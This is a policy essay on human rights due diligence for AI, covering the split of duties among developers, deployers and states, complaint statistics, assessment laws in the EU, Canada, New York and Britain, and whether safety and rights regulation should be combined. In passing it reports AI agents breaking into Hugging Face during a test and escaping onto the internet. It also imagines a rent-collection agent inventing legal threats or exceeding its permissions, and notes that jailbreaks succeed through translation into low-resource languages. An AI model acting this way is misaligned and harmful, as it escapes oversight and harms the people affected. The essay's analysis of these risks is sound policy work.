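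A developer can still assess broad functions in sensitive settings. It can test how well its model summarises testimony, ranks people or follows limits on its actions, then consider how errors would affect people in welfare, health care or policing. For uses that could cause the most severe harm, it could require customers to describe and assess their planned use before they get access. It should also check regularly for unexpected uses and add them to its assessment.

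Looking for new uses needs to be a duty, because a developer that knows of a harm has to respond to it and could otherwise prefer not to find out. The developer of an open-weight model can't look for new uses in this way, so it has to test more before release, and each deployer has to test more afterwards.

Even a careful developer may not be able to tell what went wrong. An official might make a bad decision because the model misread a letter, the deployer gave the model poor instructions, the letter was wrong, or the official ignored a correct summary. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists the difficulty of identifying the cause of a harm among the problems with existing protections. An investigation therefore needs information from everyone involved.

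### Dividing the work

Companies sometimes deny responsibility when they share it with others. Spain's data protection authority fined the national football league over the alleged lack of a data protection assessment before stadiums began using biometric identification systems. The league contested the fine, arguing that it wasn't responsible for processing the biometric data. A contract that assigned each task in advance would at least shorten such a dispute.

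| Party | What it should assess | What it should tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's abilities; its errors by language and group; severe uses it can foresee | Tell deployers about test results, known faults and coming updates |
| Deployer | Its own use, the people affected, how staff behave and what actually happens | Tell the developer about errors and new uses; tell affected people that it uses AI and how to object |
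| State | Whether the law permits the use; harms across several deployers; its own purchases | Publish a register of systems; warn deployers about faults found elsewhere |

The deployer needs enough notice of an update to test it. The developer could give 30 days' notice and keep the old version available for another 60, so the deployer can run both on the same cases. Both parties should record which version handled each case. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that Amsterdam responded to a public records request by releasing several versions of Smart Check and data on real applicants, which let journalists examine what had changed.

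A small deployer may find it hard to get this information. In its report to the UN Human Rights Council, the Working Group points out that few companies design and develop AI, which limits buyers' choice and can lock them into one supplier. Public buyers also have little time to question what suppliers tell them. The group suggests that businesses combine their influence and use purchasing to demand documents such as a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. It thinks transparency about algorithms should take precedence over trade secrets where the risk to human rights is high.

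Chile has written standard tender terms for requesting statistical measures of fairness, further data protection measures and bias analyses from suppliers. A buyer should also secure the right to new results throughout the contract, because the supplier has much less reason to provide them after being paid. Sanchez-Graells (2025) notes in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that the Working Group covers both public and private purchasing. That is useful because a welfare office and a bank may buy the same model and discover different faults.

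The state has to follow its own rules too. It regulates AI, buys it and uses it on people who often can't choose another provider. A ministry that runs a system and supervises it has a reason to overlook problems, so an independent body should also have the power to suspend the system.

### An agent that deals with tenants

Suppose a housing association with 20,000 tenants uses an AI agent to reduce unpaid rent. The agent reads rent accounts, writes to tenants and negotiates repayment plans. The tenants never chose to use it, and few can move house to avoid it.

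The developer should test whether each version of the agent invents legal threats or goes beyond its permissions. It should also provide a complete record of the agent's actions and a way to restrict them. The association has to decide which actions to permit, name a responsible manager and tell tenants how to reach a person. The regulator could compare complaints across all the landlords that use the agent.

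If an AI agent handles 400 rent accounts a day and an update makes it mistake a late housing benefit payment for missed rent in 1 per cent of them, it will send four false demands a day. A monthly review would catch the problem after about 120 false demands, while a daily review would catch it after about four. Agents therefore need much more frequent checks than tools whose results an official reviews before acting on them.

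The association also has to choose its indicators carefully. Unpaid rent may fall because the agent has persuaded frightened tenants to accept plans they can't afford. The association should record how many plans fail within three months and phone a random sample of tenants to ask what they gave up to pay.

If the association wants to let the agent file eviction claims in court, this new tool should trigger a new assessment even if the model hasn't changed. Because an eviction is hard to put right, a person should read the whole file before any claim goes to court, and have enough time to disagree with the agent.

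The agent will also affect people who aren't tenants. It might write to a relative who guaranteed the rent, or to someone with the same name as a tenant. A notice sent only to tenants wouldn't reach them, so every message should identify the agent and explain how to challenge it. If a tenant uses her own agent, the two programs might agree on a plan that neither she nor a member of staff has read. She should have a few days to cancel it.

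### Complaints as evidence and as a route to remedy

People can complain about a system only if they know it exists. The Working Group therefore recommends notifying people before deployment and again when a system affects their rights. *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), which records the presentation of its report, mentions opaque complaint mechanisms, legal barriers and limited corporate accountability as further obstacles.

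Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but their number is a poor guide to how common a harm is. Suppose the welfare office had launched its original tool, which wrongly flagged 1,800 members of the majority and 500 members of the minority. Among the majority, 60 per cent know that the office used a tool, 50 per cent of those know where to complain, and 20 per cent of those complain. For the minority, the figures are 40, 30 and 20 per cent.

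- majority: 1,800 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 108 complaints
- minority: 500 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 12 complaints

Both groups would then make 12 complaints per 10,000 claimants. The office might conclude that it treated them equally, although the tool wrongly flagged the minority 2.5 times as often.

The office can still use complaints as an early warning. It would normally get about ten a month, including one from the minority. If complaints arrive independently, an alarm set at 18 a month would go off by chance only about once in six years. But it would not go off if the minority's complaints rose from one to five a month, because the total would reach only 14. A separate alarm set at four minority complaints a month would probably detect that increase, and would go off by chance only about once in four years.

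When a complaint reveals an error in the tool, the office should correct every decision the error affected. If a claimant shows that the tool counted her student loan as income, the office should check the decisions of all other claimants with student loans and correct any with the same error. It should also tell the supplier, which can warn other offices. This would help the people least able to complain themselves.

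The claimant may not be able to show why the tool flagged her, because the office and the supplier have the records. The Working Group wants to shift the burden of proof to businesses and public authorities. Under such a rule, she might have to show that the office used the tool and that she lost money, and the office would then have to show that the tool hadn't treated her unlawfully.

If the rule covered every fact in a dispute, a small business with poor records could lose a case even if it had done nothing wrong. The rule makes more sense for facts that only the deployer or the developer can know, and it would give both a good reason to keep proper records.

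An internal complaints office can correct simple mistakes quickly, but claimants may not trust it to judge the organisation that runs it. The Working Group suggests that independent bodies could handle complaints, and the UN human rights office wants people to have a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and get human review. The reviewer should be able to restore a payment immediately, since a decision after six months may come too late to prevent the claimant from losing their flat.

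### The cost and privacy of monitoring

Monitoring can itself interfere with people's rights. To check for discrimination, the welfare office needs to know who belongs to which group, and claimants may have good reasons not to tell a government their ethnicity. A random check of unflagged claims means examining the finances of people nobody suspects. The office should therefore check no more claims than it needs to and never use information about ethnicity to decide an individual claim.

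A national statistics office could hold the sensitive data, match them with the tool's results and give the welfare office only totals. Totals can still identify someone in a very small group, so the statistics office might add random noise to each one. A standard method, differential privacy, often draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, and for a simple count the standard deviation is:

√2 / ε

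A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, the noise is typically about 3. This makes little difference to a count of 500 wrong flags, but it could turn a count of 4 into 1 or 7. The method is therefore least useful for small groups, whose members are easiest to identify. The office may learn more from these people through confidential interviews arranged by an organization they trust.

Developers of general-purpose models who read customers' conversations to look for harmful uses may see patients' symptoms or the names of journalists' sources. To limit this, they can have software sort conversations into broad categories and let staff read individual ones only after a serious alert. Deployers can report patterns of errors without passing on whole files.

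Monitoring also takes staff time. If the welfare office investigated 1,000 random claims a year and spent three hours on each, it would need about two full-time employees, which an office with 100,000 claimants could spare. A town with 2,000 claimants, 200 of them from the minority, could check every file and still have too few cases to reliably distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

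Three such towns would together have 600 minority claimants, which is just about enough. The Working Group already encourages businesses that buy from the same developers to share information about risks, and public offices could share their monitoring results too. The towns would have to use the same version of the tool and count errors the same way, so the supplier's contract should require a common format from the start.

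## What required assessments have achieved

The welfare office and the housing association need checks that cost money, and many organisations won't pay for them unless a law requires it. Sanchez-Graells quotes the UN Working Group's finding that states, too, are "largely procuring and deploying AI systems" without safeguards such as human rights impact assessments. A few laws now make assessments compulsory, mainly for organisations that use AI rather than those that develop it.

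### Who has to carry out an assessment

| Law | Who must assess | When it applies | Reach to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance | From 2 December 2027 | Indirect: they must give documentation to companies that build on their models |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States, for their public authorities; each state decides what to do about other companies | In states that have ratified it, once five have done so | Only if a state chooses |
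| EU corporate due diligence directive | Very large companies | From July 2029 | Direct for the largest, but mostly for harm among their suppliers |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Since April 2020 | Only as suppliers |

Article 27 covers the use of high-risk AI systems, which include tools that help to decide who gets welfare benefits. An office in the EU would have to describe:

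1. how it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the system may affect
4. what specific harm they could suffer
5. how staff will oversee the system
6. what the office will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The office must send the results to a regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval, and it must update the assessment when the facts change. The Act encourages the office to consult claimants but doesn't require it. The Act's main scale of fines doesn't list Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends on national law. EU lawmakers postponed the duty from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

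The Council of Europe's treaty is broader in principle. States that join must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the treaty covers the design, development, use and decommissioning of AI. But Doughty Street Chambers' *The artificial intelligence framework convention* explains that states must apply it only to public authorities and companies acting for them, and may decide how to treat everyone else. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect.

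The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a state could argue that the treaty covers such tests. The state would still need a national law that applied to OpenAI.

The EU's corporate due diligence directive applies directly to companies, but lawmakers narrowed it in early 2026. It originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. Google, Microsoft and Meta are large enough to be covered, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably are too.

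These companies would mainly have to assess their own operations and suppliers. In 2023, Time reported that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI through a contractor had earned less than $2 an hour. A supply-chain assessment should find problems like that. It would probably not cover a welfare office's misuse of the finished model, because the directive's rules on customers concern the distribution, transport and storage of products.

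*Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that several national supply chain laws may cover AI companies now or soon, and that the companies aren't meeting their obligations.

### The British proposals

The most ambitious recent plan to put duties on developers comes from the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its inquiry began in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. The committee's report of 14 September 2026 makes 20 formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

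The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that British law mostly applies when someone puts an AI system to use. Large developers can therefore pass liability to customers who have less money and are less able to find or prevent a fault. The committee wants to assign responsibility to whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, depending on their role and the severity of the risk. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that a new regulator could test systems, take them off the market and order remedies for individuals without prohibitive costs to them. Developers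 of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, which can currently test them only if the developer agrees.

This plan would apply directly to frontier developers and ban the development of very powerful systems that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including systems that could evade human control. A regulator could hardly enforce that ban without capability thresholds, which the companies and the EU are still trying to define. The committee proposes due diligence in general terms, while IPIE (2025), a scientific panel that gave evidence, recommended mandatory human rights impact assessments for high-risk systems.

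Britain's data protection regulator disagreed, telling the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy are complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That may be right about privacy, but a claimant who lost her benefits after being wrongly flagged for fraud would need more than data protection.

Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, worry that a single regulator could lack specialist knowledge of fields such as health care. They point out that companies update AI after its release, and they quote a businessman who fears that small companies would face compliance costs designed for much larger ones. The committee's plan partly addresses this last concern by reserving the heaviest duties for the gravest risks. Repeating assessments would be a better response to frequent updates than not requiring any.

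Ministers had shown little enthusiasm for binding duties of this kind. In June, a peer asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's treaty, which it signed in 2024. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the minister's answer that the treaty is flexible and creates no new human rights obligations. If that is right, Britain could ratify the treaty without having to change much.

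In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. Three weeks later, he told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the government couldn't rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology. But the measures he announced were mainly about cyber defence and responding to incidents.

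The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November and had not appeared three days later. In its eventual reply, the government promised only to keep the existing framework under review. It did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or legal powers for AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

Other MPs have since asked for similar powers. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists gaps that include the lack of any legal right to examine models or power to stop them. The committee wants a regulator that can pause risky training and require independently scrutinised safety assessments before release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

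The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed four international guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, but none mentions human rights.

### Facebook in Myanmar

The best-known assessment of a technology company was voluntary. In 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalists had spread hatred of them on Facebook for years. Facebook later commissioned BSR to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar and published the full report in November 2018. BSR's staff visited the country twice and consulted about 60 people.

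Facebook accepted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. BSR recommended, among other things, a formal human rights policy, stricter enforcement of hate speech rules, and preparations for Myanmar's 2020 election. It also recommended support for a switch to Unicode, the international standard for encoding text. Many phones in Myanmar used an incompatible system called Zawgyi, which made it harder for software to detect hate speech.

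Facebook did some of this. It stopped offering Zawgyi to new users and, in 2021, published a human rights policy. Reuters found that it had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015, and by late 2018 it had about 100. But the hiring began before the report came out, when journalists and UN investigators were already criticising the company, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement was due to BSR.

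The changes also left serious gaps. In March 2022, the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements that called for violence against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. Eight advertisements are too few to estimate how often Facebook's checks failed, but these were blatant, and the company had promised to watch Myanmar closely.

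BSR's work was useful for judging what Facebook should do next, but it came too late for the people who had fled. An assessment around 2014, when cheap mobile internet was bringing millions of people in Myanmar online, could have shown that Facebook had almost nobody who could read their posts.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required a narrower kind of assessment since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose job applicants or employees for promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio:

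impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 200 women (15 per cent) and 50 of 250 men (20 per cent), the women's impact ratio is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law requires the employer to publish this ratio but doesn't require it to improve the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers to test what a job applicant could find. The students found 18 audit reports (from fewer than 5 per cent of the employers) and 13 notices about the use of a tool.

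The other 373 hadn't necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does that. Some employers may not have used such a tool. But outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is why the study calls the result "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason to stay silent. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Fines can accumulate daily only if the city notices the violation.

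In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that New York City seldom enforced its law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and when the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators sent three quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The department found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

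The low number of complaints is unsurprising, because people can't complain about tools they don't know are being used. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore miss most violations of a law meant to reveal those tools.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's scheme has run for longer. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire of about 100 questions before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people, and must publish the result. The answers produce a risk score, which places the system at one of four levels:

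| Level | Share of the maximum risk score | Who makes the final decision | Approval needed to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25 per cent | The system may | None |
| II | 26 to 50 per cent | The system may | None |
| III | 51 to 75 per cent | A person must | Head of the department |
| IV | Above 75 per cent | A person must | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for reducing risks, the questionnaire deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. A system that scores 55 per cent would fall below 50, from level III to level II, and could make decisions without a person. Departments should get some credit for good safeguards, but the deduction doesn't depend on whether those safeguards address the harm that raised the score. Good data protection could help a department avoid the requirement for a human decision even if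 the main danger was that people would be wrongly refused benefits.

Canadian government departments have published few assessments compared with the number of systems in use. In 2024, Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, released a register of 303 automated tools that the government had used or tried. The government's website listed 18 impact assessments at the time.

The 6 per cent from dividing 18 by 303 isn't a compliance rate, because Redden's register included pilots, older systems and tools that made no decisions about individuals, many of which didn't need an assessment. As in New York, outsiders couldn't tell how many were exempt. The government made this easier in November 2025 by publishing a register of more than 400 AI systems. If that register also stated why each system did or didn't need an assessment, journalists and researchers could calculate the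 compliance rate.

Under the Canadian scheme, a person refused a visa or a benefit can sometimes read what the department knew about its system's risks, which few other countries offer. But the published documents mostly record a department's answers about its own plans, and they don't show whether fewer people received wrongful decisions after the assessment.

### What frontier developers publish

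The older technology companies have the most experience with human rights assessments. Microsoft, Google and Meta all had human rights policies before they released their chatbots, and all three belong to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members accept outside assessments of how they respond to government demands for data or censorship.

Google has shown that an early assessment can change a product. In 2019, it published a summary of BSR's assessment of a planned tool for recognising celebrities in videos. Google then limited the tool to approved media customers, restricted it to a list of professional celebrities and let them opt out. These changes improved a tool with a single purpose, but a chatbot has thousands of uses and its developer can't restrict the people it affects to a short list.

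In 2025, BSR published an assessment of the whole generative AI industry, from data suppliers to users. A developer can use it as a checklist of possible harms, although it can't show how often a particular model gives bad advice to a refugee or ranks women below men.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which report tests of a new model. These often include tests for biased answers and for dangerous advice to vulnerable users, which an impact assessor would want. However, a system card usually starts from the model's behaviour rather than the people affected, and a welfare office couldn't learn from a low average bias score how the model treats seasonal workers.

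The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed both the companies and the questions, so the drop partly reflects a harder test.

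The index doesn't measure respect for human rights, so a company could score well by openly describing a harmful product. But companies were particularly secretive about how people used their models and what effects the models had after release, which outsiders need to know to judge whether an impact assessment was accurate.

### Making assessments more than paperwork

Critics often call impact assessments a box-ticking exercise. New York's law is good evidence for this, because an employer can comply in full without making its tool any fairer. Canada's questionnaire is better because a high score triggers stricter duties, but a department still scores its own answers.

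One remedy is to let people challenge a poor assessment in court, as France has done for its largest companies. A 2017 law requires these companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing human rights abuses, including abuses by their suppliers. In 2023, after a trade union sued, a Paris court found that the postal company La Poste had described its risks too vaguely to set priorities. It ordered the company to map them properly, improve its checks on subcontractors and consult unions on a complaints system. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025.

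The French court refused to order the specific measures against illegal work that the union wanted, because it considered these the company's decision. Court review improved the assessment but did not guarantee a better outcome for workers. The same approach could work for AI, but only if the assessment is detailed enough for a court to examine and claimants know it exists.

Another suggestion is to involve outsiders in writing the method. Pielemeier describes an October 2026 letter on human rights in AI governance, signed by 84 academics, experts and civil society groups, mostly from outside the rich Western countries. They favour frameworks that companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop together. Such a group might have noticed that New York's law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, but it couldn't have made the city check on those employers.

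### Who pays the assessor

New York bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the tool's supplier, but the employer or supplier still chooses and pays the auditor. GNI accredits the firms that assess its members, although each company chooses and pays its assessor. In the 2018/2019 round, GNI's board found that all 11 companies assessed, including Facebook, were making good-faith efforts to follow its principles. All 11 may have deserved that finding, but outsiders can't learn much from it because every company received it.

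There is unusually good evidence that a different way of paying auditors can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with 473 factories that needed pollution audits. Normally, each factory hired its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

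Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment combined several changes, so it didn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than harm to human rights. But an AI regulator could copy most of the design by assigning assessors from an approved list and asking a second team to repeat a sample of their tests. Anthropic already wants assessors assigned at random for safety evaluations. New York and Canada haven't adopted such a system for their AI assessments.

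### The power to stop a product

An assessor who finds a serious problem usually can't delay the launch. BSR could only advise Facebook, and a New York auditor can't stop an employer from using a tool. Under Article 27, the regulator will receive the assessment but won't need to approve it. Canada's rule for level IV systems is an exception because ministers can refuse permission. However, the department's own answers determine whether a system reaches that level.

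The UK committee wants prior approval and a power to withdraw systems. European regulators have already tried something similar with frontier developers, using data protection law. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish regulator complained that it hadn't seen a data protection impact assessment. Google launched Bard a month later, after talks with the regulator, and gave users more information and control over their data. It also agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

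Italy's regulator had been stricter that spring, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks and restored access after explaining its use of data more clearly, adding an age check and giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training.

These cases show that a regulator can delay a chatbot without destroying the developer's business. They are also the clearest examples of a legal duty changing a frontier developer's product. But both regulators were concerned with personal data, and the Italian one also with children. Neither case established whether the chatbot gave worse answers to minorities or whether a deployer could safely use it to judge benefit claims.

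### Summaries and full reports

Many laws, including New York's, only require organisations to publish a summary of their assessments. Under the EU AI Act, public bodies must put a summary of their Article 27 assessment in a database that is partly closed to the public. A summary can protect witnesses and trade secrets, but the organisation may also leave out the most embarrassing findings.

In 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, published only a few pages about an assessment of its effects in India, although human rights groups had asked for the whole report. Two months later, it published in full BSR's review of how Meta had moderated posts about Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users, and had no software for detecting hostile speech in Hebrew.

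The review made 21 recommendations, and Meta answered each one. It promised to carry out ten of them and parts of four more, agreed to study six, and rejected one. These specific answers are much more useful than a general promise to learn lessons, because readers could check a year later whether Meta had done what it promised.

In December 2023, Human Rights Watch examined 1,050 cases in which Meta had removed or restricted posts on Facebook and Instagram during the first two months of the war in Gaza. It judged that 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestinians. The group had asked people to send in examples, so these figures don't measure how often Meta made mistakes overall. They do suggest that problems identified in the earlier review persisted. Full publication had at least given Human Rights Watch a list of promises against which to judge the company.

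## Whether one system can serve safety and human rights

Türk wants developers to build agreed safety standards into their human rights due diligence. A single process would then have to cover both an agent that breaks into a hospital's network and a tool that wrongly stops a family's benefits. The main doubt is whether the same people, on the same timetable, could do both jobs well.

### The case for joining them

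Human rights law protects life and health whether the danger comes from a stopped payment or an engineered virus. According to The Tribune, Türk warned in his letter that every human right is in danger, from privacy and health to life itself. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that the British Parliament's human rights committee also counts AI that spreads harm beyond human control among the risks to human rights, alongside discrimination and breaches of privacy.

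The legal basis for this is fairly strong. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, concluded that a state can violate the right to life by failing to deal with a reasonably foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. The committee's interpretations don't bind states, but the United States has ratified the covenant. If its government knew that a model could take over hospital networks, it would have trouble arguing that it had no duty to protect anyone until an attack happened.

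There is also a practical argument, because safety evaluators and rights assessors need many of the same records.

| Record | What a safety evaluator looks for | What a rights assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Log of an agent's actions | The control it defeated | The people whose files it opened |
| Refusal tests in many languages | A way round the safeguards | Speakers who get less protection |
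| History of model versions | Old test results that no longer hold | The version behind a wrong decision |
| Incident reports and complaints | A fault that is spreading | People who need a remedy |

The language tests are the best example of how one system can serve both safety and human rights. According to the Global Network Initiative's summary of a July 2026 meeting in Geneva, models are significantly easier to jailbreak in languages with few digital resources, so an attacker may only have to translate a request. A developer that fixes this fault also protects ordinary speakers of those languages.

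Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* describes a legal scholar's proposal for a single framework based on the interests AI can harm, including privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. The scholar mentions the attack on Hugging Face and the death of a 14-year-old boy who had used a Character.ai chatbot heavily. His mother sued, and in January 2026 Google and Character.ai agreed to settle. A single death is far below the thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks, but a law based on protected interests could cover it.

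### The case for keeping them apart

A developer can measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks before releasing it, but the model's effect on rights depends on who uses it and for what. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) reports that Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law thinks assessors must examine AI agents by specific use and sector. The same technology can book a haircut or help select people for deportation. Wisniak is especially worried about policing and immigration enforcement because the people affected are least able to object.

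If a joint report were due before release, its chapter on rights would contain many guesses. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which companies treat due diligence as a compliance exercise and finish it before the product arrives. A joint report would need a second deadline, some months after release, for evidence from actual use.

A system that covers both subjects can also neglect one of them. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks. A joint regulator with a tight budget might make the same choice.

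An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel found that the company had mistakenly taken falling rates of ordinary injuries as a sign that major accidents were under control too. An AI regulator that judged its success by how many complaints it resolved could become equally complacent about a rare catastrophe.

A combined score would make both mistakes easier. Suppose a regulator gives safety 70 per cent of the weight and rights 30 per cent. A developer that scores 95 for safety and 30 for rights gets:

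0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 30 = 75.5

If a regulator combines safety and human rights into one score with a pass mark of 70, a developer can pass despite a very low score for rights. The regulator can avoid this by setting a separate pass mark for each.

A joint standard might also attract fewer governments. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares states' statements at the UN's Global Dialogue in July. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights. Leaving rights out of one statement doesn't mean a state opposes them, and Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. But a diplomat who wants China to accept a short list of weapons tests has a reason to leave rights out. The governments and companies behind the Paris Declaration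 left them out even though China wasn't taking part.

### The critique of model-centred risk

*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that much of the debate treats risk as an objective property of AI models, although people choose which dangers to name and measure. That choice also affects who is responsible. If the danger lies in the model, it seems natural to ask the engineers who built it for better safeguards. But someone whom an AI system has already harmed needs an explanation and a remedy, which better safeguards in the next version do not provide.

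Domino and Weedon cite the attack on Hugging Face as one example. Press reports of a "rogue" agent drew attention to the machine rather than the people who had designed the test. The independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, although they described several human decisions that had contributed to the attack. Domino and Weedon are right about this case, because people at OpenAI restarted the tests in July after agents had already got onto the internet, and no measurement of a model's abilities could explain that decision.

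Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, similarly complain that people often present AI risk as science fiction when harms from predictive policing, face recognition and AI-assisted abuse of women are already well documented. They are right about the documented harms, but the complaint about science fiction was out of date when they published it in late July, because OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had attacked another company.

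The open letter "Centering Human Rights in AI Governance" (Association for Progressive Communications, *MAP-AI Open Letter*, October 2026) tries to address both safety and human rights. It welcomes the warnings from AI companies' leaders and employees but says they should reinforce attention to existing harms rather than displace it. These harms include biased outputs, exploitation of the workers who prepare data, environmental damage, surveillance and unlawful military uses.

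The 84 signatories want governments to base AI rules and international cooperation on human rights law. They want leading companies to commit to the UN's Guiding Principles or apply them more thoroughly, and they don't want urgency to become an excuse for closed negotiations.

However, the signatories prefer several connected initiatives to one comprehensive treaty with a global regulator. This is more realistic, since governments are far from agreeing on such a treaty, but it also lets a developer tell each body that a problem belongs to another. The British committee instead wants one AI law and one regulator, at least within a single country.

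### Why extreme dangers need special rules

Specialists in catastrophic risk have a good reply to Domino and Weedon. A welfare office can learn from 500 wrongly flagged claimants, but a regulator can't wait for epidemics to happen before it acts, so it has to rely on tests and on estimates of events that have never happened. Consultation is also less useful for these risks, because few people can judge whether a model's instructions for altering a virus would work, and discussing the details in public could help someone who wanted to alter one.

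These are good reasons to have specialist teams and keep some findings secret. They don't justify secrecy about who approved a release, which warnings that person received or who will compensate the victims. Domino and Weedon's questions about accountability therefore apply to extreme dangers too.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation covers both reactor accidents and ordinary workplace injuries at nuclear sites. It uses different specialists for each, and publishes many of its safety assessments while keeping sites' security plans secret. An AI regulator could work similarly, with shared records, two specialist teams and two separate decisions.

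Either team should be able to hold back a release, although this would lead to more false alarms. If each team wrongly blocked 5 per cent of acceptable models, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block nearly 10 per cent.

### Publishing assessments without dangerous details

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* asks companies to publish the findings of their due diligence and impact assessments. Publication is difficult when a finding is dangerous. For example, a report that explains exactly how a model helped a novice make a virus would also contain some of the instructions for making it.

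Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011, after two research teams made bird flu spread between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the teams to leave out important details of their methods. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, the board supported publication, and both papers came out that year. The decision took months because the researchers had finished their experiments before anyone settled what they could publish.

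Governments can misuse secrecy too. American officials cited national security when they restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Domino and Weedon note that the officials gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and that Anthropic disputed the danger. Outsiders could not judge who was right.

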